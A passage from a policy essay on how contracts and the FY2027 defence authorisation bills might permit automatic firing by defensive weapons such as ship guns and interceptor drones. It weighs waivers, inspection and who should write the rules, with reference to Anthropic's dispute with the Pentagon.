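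**The interceptor drone.** Under the clause, the interceptor must break off when its target turns away. The target may come back, but a long chase takes the interceptor over ground that nobody has assessed and gradually stops being defensive. Schiff's bill would stop any uncrewed platform that loses its radio link from choosing new targets, so a jammed interceptor could still destroy the drone its operator had selected but not switch to another. An enemy could exploit that rule by jamming first, which is a reason to keep guns on the ground as well.

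**The launch site.** Suppose a radar traces a rocket back to its launcher and a gun automatically fires there. This passes loose versions of all four tests, since the shot may prevent the next rocket, the launcher is an object, an attack is under way and someone is watching. The clause excludes it only because the target must be in flight towards the base. That condition matters because people stand near launchers, and a launcher may be parked beside a school. Weighing the possible harm to people nearby is a moral judgement, and an operator can still make it and approve the shot.

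**The space-based interceptor.** The clause allows automatic fire at a warhead on its way to a city because few harmless objects resemble one. A rocket whose engines are still burning is a more attractive target because it has not yet released any decoys, but its destination may be uncertain, and it could be carrying a satellite or astronauts. Requiring approval might make this kind of interception unworkable, which would be a serious loss, but mistakenly shooting down another nuclear power's space launch could start a war.

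**The armed drone.** The clause protects only people and the things they are in, so it excludes an armed drone, which the Pentagon exempts. A crewed bomber on the same attack mission would qualify, because its crew could die in the time it takes a human to approve firing. A developer could reasonably also allow the drone to fire at missiles already flying towards it, since that endangers few people, but should not allow it to fire at the radar that guides them.

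### Does any line separate defence from attack?

Emil Michael told Anthropic that the Pentagon sees no distinction between defensive and offensive weapons. This is largely true of hardware. An interceptor drone that can ram another drone can also ram a truck, and a model that identifies radar tracks for a ship's defence can also identify them for an attack.

However, a contract can permit one use of a weapon and prohibit another instead of classifying the hardware, as the launch-site case does with a gun that might also defend the base. Tan makes the related point that a weapon's autonomy depends on the choice to let it act alone as well as on its technical capacity, as with Anduril's Altius drone.

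Outsiders may not be able to tell how a weapon was used, which is a problem for rules that govern use. Tan describes the Turkish Kargu-2 drone, whose manufacturer says that an operator carries out its precision strikes. A 2021 UN report on Libya led some analysts to conclude that Kargu-2 drones had attacked autonomously, which the manufacturer disputes. Rules on use can be easy to break undetected, especially when breaking them takes only a change to a list of targets. The sample clause relies on its records for this reason.

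### Objections to any exception

Michael also argued that nobody can foresee what the armed forces will need. A clause that describes conditions instead of naming weapons works fairly well for new weapons, because a laser invented in 2029 can meet the same conditions as a gun from 1980. It works less well for new threats, and the sample clause already misses a current one. An uncrewed boat full of explosives is not "in flight", so the clause would not let a ship fire at it automatically.

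Regular revision and a narrow waiver would help. *The NDAA*, an analysis by Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) for the research group LawAI, suggests that Congress keep some ability to waive detailed rules and consider an expiry date one or two years away. A contract could do the same. The 2026 defence act offers a model for the waiver. The Pentagon must send Congress an unclassified notice within 30 days giving the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. Basumallik and colleagues note that it need not report again if the waiver runs longer than expected. A waiver in a contract should therefore end on a fixed date.

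Waivers raise the opposite worry, that exceptions will grow until little of the rule is left. The Pentagon's own exemption grew when the 2023 edition added the defence of uncrewed vehicles. An expiry date is the best protection, because the exception then ends unless someone renews it, but a developer with a large contract at stake will be reluctant to let it lapse. Publishing the wording would at least let employees and competitors see each expansion.

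Better defence can also encourage attack. Suppose a country can stop 40 missiles and its rival has 200. If the rival fires first, 160 get through, and the country's defences have reduced the damage by a fifth. If the country strikes first and destroys 150 of the missiles, only 10 of the remaining 50 get through, a reduction of four-fifths. Missile defences are therefore worth most to whoever strikes first, and the rival knows this. This reasoning helped produce the 1972 treaty that limited American and Soviet missile defences. The United States left the treaty in 2002.

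The argument is strong against a national shield but weak against a ship gun, which cannot protect a country from retaliation. It applies equally whether a person or a computer fires the interceptors, so a limit on automatic fire would not address the problem. A developer that accepts the argument should therefore stay out of national missile defence altogether.

The last objection is that a developer cannot see whether the customer meets the conditions. That is mostly true, but it is also true of a complete ban. An exception makes violations harder to recognise, because permitted and prohibited fire can look alike from outside. The developer should therefore rely on test results before deployment and records afterwards, which an inspector can examine. If the Pentagon refuses any inspection, the developer has only the customer's word, and should decide on that basis whether to sell.

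### Who should write the rule?

The case against letting companies set the conditions is about accountability. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in Anthropic's appeals court case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, its senior fellow Thayer (2026) argues that a supplier embedded in military systems should not keep "a private veto over lawful operations". Thayer accepts that a company may decline the government's business. The objection is therefore to companies that sell with conditions, and it is weaker where the conditions are clear before the sale and nobody has to call the company during an attack.

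A company knows things about its model that the customer may not, such as how the model behaves when evidence contradicts its instructions. This knowledge qualifies the company to say what the model has not been shown to do safely, but not to decide how much risk a ship's crew should bear. The company's rule also stops applying when the Pentagon changes supplier.

The Pentagon knows the weapons and the threats, but it would be writing limits on itself, and it now has orders to update its directive and then review it every year. Congress can bind every supplier and every administration until it changes the law. *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, published in October 2026 by the Center for American Progress, a think tank, urges it to do so in the defence authorisation act for 2027. But Congress is slow and poorly placed to set error rates for a radar classifier.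 The most sensible division is for Congress to define the defensive exception and require tests and records, and for the Pentagon to set technical limits for each weapon. A developer would then need to add only what its own model's weaknesses require, but until Congress acts, the developer's clause has to cover more than it should.

### The proposals in Congress

Some proposals would leave little room for automatic defence. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants a human operator to approve each target "with enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment". Read literally, that requirement would end Phalanx's automatic mode. ARI's 2026 letter to the armed services committees, *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons*, asks for service members to hold final authority over lethal autonomous weapons, but does not specify whether a commander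 could exercise that authority in advance.

The Senate bills leave more room for defensive weapons. Schiff's bill requires a commander to be accountable for each engagement "or class of engagements", so a captain could authorise fire at a type of missile beforehand. But it defines autonomous weapons less carefully, as those that can "identify, select, or engage" targets by themselves. The "or" could bring in an ordinary missile that homes in on a target the pilot chose. Kelly's bill requires certification only for weapons "capable" of selecting and engaging targets without supervision. Phalanx could do that if its crew stopped supervising it, so the bill's separate sentence on interceptors is useful, though it may not settle whether Phalanx needs a certificate.

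Before the Senate committee met, NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI* reported that the committee's text might ban firing autonomous systems to kill without human authorisation. Senator Elissa Slotkin expected the committee to include a bill she had introduced in March. The committee's final wording was softer and would prohibit lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). A ship's gun could meet that standard because it allows people to exercise judgement beforehand.

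Arms Control Today reports that the committee mostly followed a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons and added large parts of Kelly's. The committee's text would make the Pentagon's existing review process law and require supervision, a means of stopping the weapon, and records. If it also keeps the directive's exemptions, supervised defensive weapons would still not need senior review. Arms Control Today does not report whether the committee kept Kelly's sentence on interceptors. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to check that the weapons work against enemies who adapt, although the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

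The House committee's version required less. One section directs the Pentagon to review its policies on autonomous weapons and AI-enabled targeting, according to *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026). Basumallik and colleagues add that the Pentagon would have a year to update those policies and would need procedures to identify who authorises, supervises and ends the use of force. This leaves the Pentagon to decide how to treat defensive weapons.

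The House committee approved its bill 44–12 on 4 June, and the Senate committee approved its own 18–9 on 12 June, according to MeriTalk. The full House had passed a bill by mid-October, and *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares that bill with the Senate committee's version.

A new text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), followed on 8 December. It provides for a joint explanatory statement, which suggests that it is the compromise between the two chambers. Both chambers still had to pass it before the president could sign it, and the Senate committee's rules on human judgement will bind the Pentagon only if the final act includes them. One section deals directly with automatic defence, covering standards for "networked, autonomous,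 kinetic capabilities" to protect against small drones.
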